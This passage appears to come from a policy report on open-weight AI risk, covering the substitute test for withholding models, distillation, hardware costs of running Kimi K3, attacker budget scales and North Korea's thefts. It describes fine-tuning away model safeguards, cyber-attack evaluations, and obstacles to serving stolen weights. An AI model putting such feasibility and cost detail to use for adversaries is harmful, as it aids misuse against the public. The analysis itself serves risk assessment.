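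Actors that cannot build a frontier model already use published weights. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites an analysis by the think tank CSIS, which found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. Sanctions had cut Russia off from developing frontier models. Any estimate based on Russia's ability to train a model would have left out this use.

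#### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous a well-funded adversary could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Because such an adversary could remove the safeguards, the study measured what the model could do without them.

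The team then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at cybersecurity. The biology version trained on specialist questions with access to a web browser. The cybersecurity version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find hidden text.

Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored one point above OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

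Cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any task on simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach, which training on a few hundred security puzzles did not fix.

The comparison with other open-weight models mattered most for the decision to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models, so they probably understated what they could do. They concluded that publication might slightly increase biological risk, and OpenAI released the weights.

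The study's scores are now out of date, and it may have understated what adaptation can do, because it used small training sets and simple software tools and did no further pretraining. The cybersecurity gains from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro were far larger than in the study, probably because Moonshot's broader training improved the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. But that was a developer's full post-training effort, and a seven-figure project might not achieve the same gains.

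### The substitute test

Withholding a model restricts an actor only by the difference between that model and the best substitute the actor can get. The fair comparison is between the two models after the actor has adapted each as well as it can:

restriction = capability of the withheld model − capability of the best substitute

The best substitute is usually an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed models by about four months on average since January 2026.

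The most recent detailed comparison by governments covers Kimi K3, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested before Moonshot published the weights in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage it completes in turning a flaw into a working attack. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

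| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 (best two models) |

The 76 percent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes evaluated the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This suits the substitute test because a published model would not have those safeguards either.

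GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity before K3, scored 24 percent on ExploitBench. Publishing K3 raised the best score among downloadable models by 8 points. Publishing one of the leading American models would have raised it by about 52 points before K3's release, or about 44 afterward. The same test can therefore support publishing one model and withholding another in the same month.

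Unlike OpenAI's study, the K3 assessment did not involve training the model to be more dangerous. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for this kind of worst-case test before open releases. K3.1 Pro has since come out, and its large gains on other cybersecurity tests suggest that the substitute is now much better than these figures indicate.

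#### A series of small steps

Wallace and colleagues recognised that the substitute test can miss the large combined effect of a series of releases that each add little. If six models in a row each raised the best open ExploitBench score by 8 percentage points, the score would go from 24 to 72 percent, and every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

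### When the gap contains the dangerous capability

Withholding a model can still be useful even though a substitute a few months behind does nearly everything the model does, because the substitute may lack the dangerous capability. K3 got partway through many of the ExploitBench tasks but never took control of the target, while the closed models took control in about half. A model that can't complete the attack is of little use to a criminal who needs a working one.

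An overall index can hide such a difference, but it can also make open-weight models look further behind in dangerous subjects than they are. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. The safety non-profit SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

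UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of early 2026 on cyber tasks. But two closed models made unusually large jumps in April, and the institute does not think its results predict whether open-weight models will do the same.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at building attacks. One possible reason is that a student model can't learn from answers its teacher refuses to give, so the teacher's safeguards may keep some dangerous skills out of the training data. A follower could still develop such skills itself through reinforcement learning, as K3.1 Pro's progress suggests.

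### Followers that depend on a leader

A developer that trains on Claude's outputs depends on Anthropic to build a model first and sell access to it, so it has not replicated Claude independently. Withholding a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which requires only outputs, but withholding public access to the model makes distillation much harder. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's cybersecurity skills.

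Suppose a leader starts selling access to a model in January, and a follower needs six months to collect its outputs, train its own model and publish it. Others can download a comparable model in July. If the leader instead keeps its model private until July, a follower that depends on the outputs cannot publish until the following January, while one that doesn't need them still publishes in July, or perhaps a few months later.

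The evidence above suggests that most large Chinese developers are closer to the second case. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the outputs of American models would set developers back temporarily, hurting independent start-ups most and big technology companies with their own data less.

A follower that relies on distillation can still outperform the original model at particular tasks if it adds good data and reinforcement learning of its own. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity results of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

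Once a follower publishes its weights, the next developer can distill from that model instead of the original leader's. The American start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself but began post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Restricting access to slow distillation can therefore protect only those of a leader's capabilities that developers cannot yet distill from a published model.

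## Costing the hardware and skill needed to run held weights

Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A laptop can run a small model, but the largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware. The claim that such weights are useless to anyone who could not have trained the model is based on this requirement. Kimi K3 is a good test of the claim because several companies and at least one user described how they got it running within days of Moonshot publishing the weights on 27 July 2026.

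### How much memory the weights need

While a model runs, its weights should be in the chips' own memory. The amount of memory is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

K3 has 2.78 trillion weights. At 16 bits each they take 5.56 terabytes (TB), as 腾讯科技 calculates, and at 4 bits about 1.4 TB.

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits by rounding the numbers, which usually makes the model slightly worse. The South Korean model A.X K2, for example, needs 646 GB at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the 4-bit version kept 99.0 percent of the average score on eleven tests, but lost about 2.5 percentage points on each of two mathematics tests.

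Developers often compress only the experts, because these contain most of the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion weights, 97 percent of them in the experts. Also compressing the other parts to 8 bits saved only 6 GiB more and reduced accuracy.

Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit experts and released it already compressed, so users don't have to round the weights themselves. The published file is 1.56 TB, rather than the 1.4 TB it would be at exactly 4 bits per weight, because the rest of the model is stored in 16 bits and each group of 4-bit numbers needs a scaling factor. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod* puts the average at about 4.49 bits per weight.

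K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. This cuts the arithmetic to about a twenty-seventh of what using all the weights would take, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts. Someone could in principle leave the weights on a disk and read the experts as needed. At 4 bits per weight, the active weights for one token take up at least 52 GB, and a fast consumer disk reads about 7 GB a second, so each token would take around seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours.

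### The chips and rent for one copy

Storing 1.4 TB takes 18 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, or 10 H200s, which have 141 GB each. The actual file is larger and needs 20 H100s or 12 H200s. Neither calculation leaves enough room for the model's working memory, which includes its record of the conversation so far, and people who have run K3 used more chips.

The table uses an H100 rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. The yearly figures are for chips running continuously.

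| Basis | H100s | H200s | H100 rent per hour | H100 rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 bits per weight | 18 | 10 | $36–54 | $320,000–470,000 |
| The published file | 20 | 12 | $40–60 | $350,000–530,000 |
| Installations that worked | 32 | 16 | $64–96 | $560,000–840,000 |

The 32-chip figure comes from Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Hyperstack rents out chips and wants customers to run K3 on them, but it published its logs. Its software cuts each layer into equal slices, one per chip, and K3's dimensions allow only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 slices. With 16, each slice is too large for an H100, so Hyperstack used 32 chips, and the weights took about 60 GB on each.

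Hyperstack paid $64 an hour, or $2 per chip, at a "spot" price, which means the provider can take the machines back when other customers want them. GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs* also lists H100s at $2 an hour, so the bottom of the range is realistic for a small customer.

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, gives the minimum for Kimi K3 as eight Nvidia B300 chips or sixteen B200s. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory in total, slightly too little to load the model's file. AMD ran one copy on eight of its MI355X chips.

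Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with very fast connections between them but, according to Northflank, has not published a minimum requirement. Sixty-four chips at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year. Hyperstack explains that the recommendation is aimed at efficiency, which improves when more chips can exchange data quickly. This efficiency matters to a company with many customers, but much less to someone who wants to run a single copy.

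Renting Hyperstack's 32-chip installation for a year would cost about $560,000. That is 0.35 percent of the $160 million for the example training run of 10^26 FLOP, or between 1 and 4 percent of the rough estimate for K3's pretraining run. An actor that needs the model only briefly could rent the installation for a week for less than $11,000. An actor that cannot rent would have to buy 32 H100s for about $1.3 million, at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier.

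### Speed

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to be very useful. The table shows how fast different installations of K3 produced tokens. The tests used different prompts and settings, so small differences in speed mean little.

| Chips | Source | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, several requests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | Hyperstack | 5.8 | 14 (4 requests) |
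| 16 H200s | A user's report | 16.8 | 147 (54 requests) |
| 16 B200s | Lambda | not reported | 298 (32 requests) |
| 16 GB300s | vLLM | 118 | not reported |
| 16 GB300s with a draft model | vLLM | 370 | not reported |

The user posted the H200 results on Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Lambda is another company that rents out chips.

Hyperstack's installation was slow partly because ordinary Ethernet cables connected its four machines, and the chips have to exchange results at each of K3's 93 layers. H100s and H200s also lack circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they convert the weights to 16 bits during each multiplication. The installation generated 5.8 tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads, but answers took longer to appear because K3 always reasons first. When Hyperstack asked it to introduce itself in one sentence, 109 of the 135 tokens were reasoning,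 and a simple word problem took almost a minute.

The draft model in the last row is a much smaller model that predicts the next few tokens. K3 checks these predictions all at once and keeps those that match its own output, which is faster than generating each token separately. The start-up Inferact trained and published the draft model, so anyone running K3 on suitable chips can get the speedup for free.

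Serving many requests together is far more efficient than serving one at a time, which is also why developers generate many attempts in parallel during reinforcement learning. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, the 16-chip installation costs $48 an hour. Serving one request at a time then costs nearly $800 per million tokens, and serving 54 at a time costs about $91. Even the lower figure is six times the $15 per million that a strong closed model typically cost in 2025.

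Large hosts get much higher throughput from each chip. vLLM reports over 2,000 tokens per second for each GB300 in its highest-throughput configuration, compared with 9 for each H200 in the user's test. The GB300 is a newer chip, and vLLM's figure may count input as well as output tokens, but most customers will still find it cheaper to buy tokens from a host than to run their own copy.

### The skill needed to serve a model

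For a popular open-weight model, other people have done most of the difficult engineering before the user starts. The vLLM team had to redesign how its program stores and reuses earlier parts of a conversation because K3 has unusual attention layers. Moonshot shared the design with the team before publishing the weights, and Nvidia and AMD wrote code for their own chips. As a result, vLLM, which is free, could run K3 on the day of its release.

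The user with 16 H200s still had several problems. vLLM put 130 GB of weights on each chip instead of the expected 98 GB, leaving too little memory for a useful conversation, so the user switched to SGLang, another free program. To get SGLang working, the user had to specify which network connection each machine should use and stop sixteen processes from interfering with one another's temporary files. Lambda warns that on its B200 machines, the chips stop and wait for each other indefinitely unless the operator changes certain settings.

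Solving problems like these takes an experienced systems engineer, but systems engineering is a much more common skill than training frontier models. AI can also help. The H200 user described the start-up scripts as "generated", presumably by a language model.

Other mistakes are easier to miss. K3 is designed to receive its own earlier reasoning back with each new message, but many client programs silently drop it, according to Hyperstack, which can make the answers unreliable. vLLM advises that low test scores are more often caused by cut-off answers than by wrong ones. An unskilled operator could therefore get noticeably worse results from a working copy than Moonshot published.

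Hyperstack had K3 running the day after Moonshot published the weights, and the software took eleven minutes to get the model running. The earlier example of withholding assumed that a group would need a month to get published weights running. That now looks longer than necessary for a group that can rent chips and hire an engineer, but a group that has to buy the chips and find somewhere to put them could easily need more than a month.

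Changing the model takes more hardware than running it. Retraining all of K3's weights means storing a correction for each one, along with other records the training program keeps, and 腾讯科技 puts the total at tens of terabytes. At 30 TB, that would fill the memory of 375 H100s. Lighter methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, which is often enough to remove safeguards or teach a narrow skill. The 32-chip installation has about 10 GB free on each chip, so even a lighter method might need more chips or a smaller model.

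### One copy and many

Hyperstack's installation would accept 49 requests at once, but they had to share working memory for about 140,000 tokens. With all 49 running, each would have fewer than 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. Agents that work on large programs need far more. The server's advertised context of one million tokens was several times more than its memory could hold.

Serving a model to the public takes far more computing capacity than running a single copy. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot had the weights, the people who built the model and a large number of chips, but it still couldn't serve everyone who wanted to subscribe.

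An organisation running 10,000 K3 agents at once would need about 3,000 chips at the rate in the user's test, which handled 54 requests on 16 H200s. The chips would cost $78 million a year at $3 per chip-hour, and each agent would write fewer than three tokens a second. A better-designed service would need far fewer chips for the same work, but it would still cost much more than running one copy.

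The leading developers are at the top of the range. Anthropic had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Divided into groups of 32, these could hold 37,500 copies of K3 and handle about 1.8 million requests at once, though slowly. If Anthropic's weights became public, almost nobody else could run them on the scale that Anthropic can.

Hardware costs limit some uses more than others. A state that wants to read all its citizens' messages, or to automate a large part of its weapons research, needs to run many copies of the model. A group planning one attack may need only one copy, in which case it would only have to pay for the 32-chip installation.

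### More computing, better results

An actor's running budget also affects how capable its model is, because a model with more compute can reason for longer, try more approaches and check its work. UK AISI measured this in early 2026 on simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones. Raising the allowance for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent without requiring more skill from the operator, and the institute saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

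On the user's 16 H200s, an attempt in which K3 writes 100 million tokens would take 69 days and cost about $79,000. A 10-million-token attempt would take a week and cost $7,900. These are upper limits, since an agent's token allowance normally includes the text it reads, which it processes much faster than it writes. On vLLM's fastest configuration, writing the same 100 million tokens would take about three days. Slow hardware can therefore limit what an actor achieves with the same weights, particularly if a target changes its passwords or fixes its software before the attempt finishes.

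Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten tries. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, an actor that can afford ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and one that can afford 22 has a 90 percent chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and a failed attack can alert the defenders. Ten tries is also a small sample. Even so, an actor that can pay for many attempts can do things that one with the same weights and a smaller budget cannot.

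This complicates the substitute test, because an attacker who cannot get a withheld model may be able to make up part of the difference by running an open-weight model for longer. A developer that tests its model with a small token allowance before publishing it may also underestimate what a well-funded attacker will do with it.

### Are weights useless without hardware?

Tse and colleagues take a moderate version of this position, concluding that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The evidence from K3 supports this for large-scale use and for retraining, but much less for running a single copy. An actor doesn't need to own chips if it can rent them for $64 an hour, and a company that rents out whole machines may not know which model a customer is running on them.

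Users of commercial hosts don't even need to rent a machine. These hosts run open-weight models on their own chips and sell access by the token, as closed developers do. vLLM names Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal among its partners for K3's launch, and NVIDIA offers the model as a trial service. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets Moonshot draw on computing capacity that other companies have paid for. Small users benefit from that capacity too, and need only a payment card and a few lines of code to use it.

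A host can supervise its customers as closely as a closed developer does, but nothing guarantees that it will, and customers can choose among hosts with different rules. Someone with a few dozen chips could also remove the safeguards from K3 and sell access to the result, so that buyers would need neither hardware nor skill. Lambda notes that K3's licence has a clause on selling the model as a service, but a criminal would ignore it.

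The same hardware can also become more useful over time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the model's weights in November for anyone to run. K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights as K3, so an actor that had already set up chips for K3 could probably switch to a model far better at attacking software without buying more chips.

#### Small models and the LLaMA leak

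The claim is weakest for small models. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. The smallest version had 7 billion weights, which take up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits each. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released a free program that ran it on a MacBook. Even the largest version, with 65 billion weights, needed only about 33 GB, so hardware stopped few people from using the leaked weights.

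If a model of K3's size leaked, few of the people who collected the LLaMA files out of curiosity could run it at home, because K3 has 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA.

Models that fit on home computers are much better than they were in 2023. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) measured the speed of compressed open-weight models on a laptop, a desktop Mac and a gaming graphics card. A 12-billion-weight model from Google (a 7 GB file) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (12 GB) ran on all three. The larger gpt-oss-120b (63 GB) ran on the desktop Mac.

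gpt-oss-120b matters for withholding because it came close to OpenAI's frontier closed model of 2025 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Hardware is no barrier to that 2025 level of capability for anyone who can buy a good desktop computer.

GMI Cloud says that Qwen3-32B, running on one H100, can do most of the work for which teams use the much larger Kimi K2.6. That may be true of routine programming and translation. The claim is less convincing for the abilities that lead developers to withhold a model, because these tend to appear first in the largest models. A small model may gain those abilities a year or two later, and anyone who wants them will then no longer need to pay to run K3.

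### How stolen weights differ

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would lack much of what makes K3 easy to run. No reputable host would offer the stolen model, so the thief would have to run it on rented or purchased chips and would pay a high price per token because they would serve few requests. If the thief tried to sell access widely, the developer would probably find out.

The thief would also need to know the model's design. The weights file usually labels its numbers, but running the model requires a program that combines them in exactly the right order. For K3, Moonshot published the design, and the vLLM team turned it into working software with help from two chip companies. A thief with only the weights of Claude or GPT would have to infer the design from the labels and the sizes of the tables, then write the program without documentation or anyone to ask. Small errors in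 the program could leave the model running but producing muddled output. The work would be much easier if the thief had also taken the developer's serving code, which an intruder who reached the weights might be able to do.

That code may not suit the thief's hardware. Anthropic runs Claude partly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and software written for these does not work on Nvidia's. The thief can move the weights to other chips, but someone has to rewrite the code that makes the model run fast. If the developer serves the model at 16 bits, the thief needs up to four times as much memory as for a 4-bit copy, or has to compress the model without the training that prepared K3 for it. *K2-Horizon* describes one difficulty with 4-bit compression, which relies on running sample text through the model to see how large its internal values get. An expert that the samples rarely use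 may later receive values outside the range allowed for it.

These obstacles would probably stop a small criminal group that had only the weights. They would delay a state with its own chips and experienced AI engineers by weeks or months. That estimate is a rough guess, because there is no confirmed public case to base it on. States are also the actors most able to steal the weights, and against them the difficulty of serving a stolen model adds little to the protection from the developer's security.

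## Comparing the costs with what different actors can spend

Training a frontier model costs roughly $800 million to $900 million: $720 million for research compute in the earlier example, $13 million to $119 million for data and about $74 million for staff. Adapting an open-weight model to one subject costs $1 million to $10 million in compute. Running one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 costs about $11,000 a week in chip rental.

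Budgets are harder to estimate than costs because extremists and criminals don't publish financial records. Two research projects have grouped attackers by their resources, though neither was designed to assess who could train a model.

### Two scales of attackers' budgets

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang of Tsinghua University describes a potential attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to write such a profile before they test a model, so that others know which attacker they had in mind. He divides money into five tiers, based mainly on what past attackers spent. All sums are in 2026 dollars.

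| Tier | Budget | Past operation | AI spending in the same tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP, 2010 ($75 at most) | A chatbot subscription |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombing in Germany, 2006 | Heavy use of a paid API |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks (about $900,000) | A small GPU cluster for fine-tuning |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the Conti ransomware group | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning |
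| Substantial | over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | Frontier pretraining |

The main source for the lower tiers is Emilie Oftedal's 2015 analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all of them cost less than $50,000. Zhang added financial records on the September 11 attacks and on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He estimated the costs of some incidents himself from police disclosures and reports on terrorist financing. He then checked the tier boundaries against current prices for chips, hacking tools and laboratory equipment.

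Zhang calls the highest tier a preliminary attempt because expensive operations are rare and their financing is hard to reconstruct. The tier also has no upper limit, so a group with $11 million is in the same tier as the US government, although $11 million would cover little more than 1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model.

A plot's cost is also a weak guide to how much the plotters could have raised. Someone who plans to use a knife has no reason to spend more than it costs. The gap between spending and resources is large for rich organisations. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that Conti extorted at least $180 million in 2021, far more than the tier for its campaigns suggests. Estimates of Aum's total wealth in 1995 reached about $1 billion.

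RAND, an American research institute, built its scale for a different purpose. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues defined five categories of operation to work out how well a developer has to protect its weights against different thieves.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
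| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

The two scales agree fairly well at the low end, and on both, $1 million is a large sum for a criminal or terrorist operation. They differ above $10 million, where Zhang's scale has a single tier and RAND's goes up to $1 billion. Most plausible frontier training costs fall between RAND's top two budgets, and neither scale divides that range further.

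RAND's figures cover only a single operation and assume that the attacker already has its tools. According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations a year in the fourth category, which would cost over $1 billion at $10 million each. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much more about what the three weaker categories could do than about the top two.

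### Which actors can meet which cost

The table compares each actor's budget with the three costs, counting only money. The budgets for individuals, extremists and gangs are based on the two scales. Those for companies, universities and middling states are guesses, since neither scale covers organisations that aren't attackers.

| Actor | Plausible budget for one project | Train at the frontier | Adapt published weights | Run a held model |
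|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | up to $10,000 | No | No | For days |
| Small extremist group | up to $50,000 | No | No | For about a month |
| Criminal gang | up to $1 million | No | Barely | Yes |
| Large criminal or sect-like organisation | $1 million to $70 million | Only the very richest | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary company or university | $1 million to $50 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Middling state | hundreds of millions or more | Yes, as a priority | Yes | Yes |
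| Major state or leading technology firm | billions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A lone individual with $10,000 could pay for six and a half days on the 32 H100s that ran Kimi K3. On the slower installation described earlier, one attempt at a simulated network attack, with 10 million tokens of output, cost up to $7,900. At that price, the individual could afford only one attempt, while a gang with $1 million could afford 126. An individual could also buy K3's output from a commercial host for a few dollars, if the host doesn't object to the requests.

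The $1 million to $10 million cost of adapting a model is for substantial training in a new subject. Removing a model's safeguards costs much less, and only one person has to do it. As Tse and colleagues point out, the modified copy can then spread to many users. The "No" for individuals and small groups therefore means that they can't do the specialist training themselves, though somebody richer or more skilled may do it for them.

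Large criminal organisations are the actors whose ability to afford replication is hardest to judge. Aum's sarin programme cost less than a tenth as much as training a frontier model, but the sect may have been rich enough to pay for both. Conti's income in 2021 would have covered about a quarter of the $720 million for research compute. If that compute gets three to six times cheaper each year, it will cost no more than Aum's programme in 16 to 26 months, though an organisation would still have to pay for staff and data.

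Ordinary companies and universities, like criminal gangs, cannot afford to replicate a withheld model, and they far outnumber the gangs. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which specialise in AI and have outside investors, spent only $141 million and $216 million respectively on research compute in a year. Most of the organisations that cannot replicate a withheld model are therefore harmless, and being unable to use its weights is a real loss to them.

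A mid-sized country could manage the $850 million cost, which is 0.17 percent of annual output in a $500 billion economy. Starting from a published base model would reduce the cost to between $420 million and $470 million. But most such countries would first have to find the chips, since all countries other than the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Epoch AI's figures.

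The leading firms can spend far more than other actors. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $850 million on compute in about eight days.

### North Korea's stolen billions

North Korea shows how much a poor and heavily sanctioned state can raise through crime. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe). *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) reports that the theft was equivalent to 22 percent of North Korea's GDP in 2025. That implies a GDP of about $29 billion.

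Earlier thefts were smaller but still large compared with the figures in the table. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, attributes $1.46 billion of the 2025 total to a single theft from the exchange Bybit. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the total since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026. For comparison, RAND cites a 2015 allegation that North Korea invested $400 million to $800 million in its cyber operations.

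Stolen cryptocurrency is hard to spend. TRM Labs reports that companies and a blockchain's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze, but they have to exchange these for ordinary money without being caught. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes thousands of seemingly automated transactions, made over days to disguise where the funds came from. The FBI has published the thieves' addresses and asked the industry to block them.

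Even so, $2.4 billion is more than three times the cost of the research compute in the example. North Korea has also earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Lee. The regime could pay for a frontier model if it wanted to, but the model would compete for this money with nuclear weapons, missiles and the conventional forces, which analysts expect to benefit from the thefts.

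The little evidence available suggests that North Korean hackers have chosen a cheap option. *The Offline Turn*, by cyberwarrior76, discusses an August 2026 report by the South Korean security firm Genians, which found that the hacking group Kimsuky was running language models on its own servers. Nobody has independently confirmed this. If it is right, the models were presumably open-weight, and the group needed neither a training run nor an account with an AI company.

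### What money does not easily buy

North Korea could pay for the compute, but it would still have to obtain the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, and sanctions block sales of computer equipment to North Korea. At $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 H100s on the open market. At twice that price, it would buy 30,000 from smugglers, if they could supply that many. Those chips could finish the example run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months.

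Chinese buyers still obtain small quantities of restricted American chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes China's ability to acquire them as sustained and adaptive. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Buyers often hide restricted chips inside large orders for many products, which makes individual purchases hard for American regulators to notice.

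In a larger case, prosecutors in Florida alleged that two men set up a fake property company and shipped 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). At 35 percent utilization, 400 A100s would take more than 70 years to complete the example run. But if they were the version with 80 gigabytes of memory, they could hold about a dozen copies of Kimi K3. Smuggling on this scale therefore provides enough chips to run a model despite export controls, but hardly helps with training one.

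Much larger schemes may exist. Fortune reported that in March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server company Supermicro on charges of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme. That sum would buy about 62,000 H100s at the price used here. If the charges are true, a buyer with China's commercial connections can obtain enough restricted hardware for a frontier run. A criminal organisation is much less likely to be able to do so.

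Legal buyers also have trouble getting chips, because they are scarce. A newcomer without long-term contracts may have to pay more and wait for delivery.

Renting computing power avoids the need to import chips. The Stimson Center's 38 North, a website that studies North Korea, warned that the country could use shell companies to reach cloud computing services, according to Data Center Dynamics. It did not accuse any provider of working with the regime. Renting would suit someone who wants to run a model, because an order for 32 chips for a week looks like many other orders. Training is harder to disguise. The example run needs about 37,000 H100s for 90 days, which would cost $160 million. Few providers would sign a contract that size without finding out who the customer was and whether it could pay. A buyer could divide the order among several companies, but chips in distant data centres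 would be idle for much of the run while data moved between them.

An owned cluster is difficult to hide because it uses so much power. At about one kilowatt each, 37,000 chips draw 37 megawatts before cooling. A government can put the cluster on a military site, although foreign intelligence services may still notice it. A criminal organisation would have to explain to the local power company why it needs that much electricity.

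Staff are the other difficulty for a secret project, because a large team is harder to keep secret than a small one. In Zhang's scheme, an organisation needs at least 100 members, and ways of keeping knowledge when people leave, before it can sustain research at the frontier. Suppose each member of a 150-person team has a 1 percent chance per year of talking, defecting or being caught. The chance that at least one does so within 18 months is 90 percent, compared with 7 percent for a team of five. The 1 percent is invented, and one leak need not end a project.

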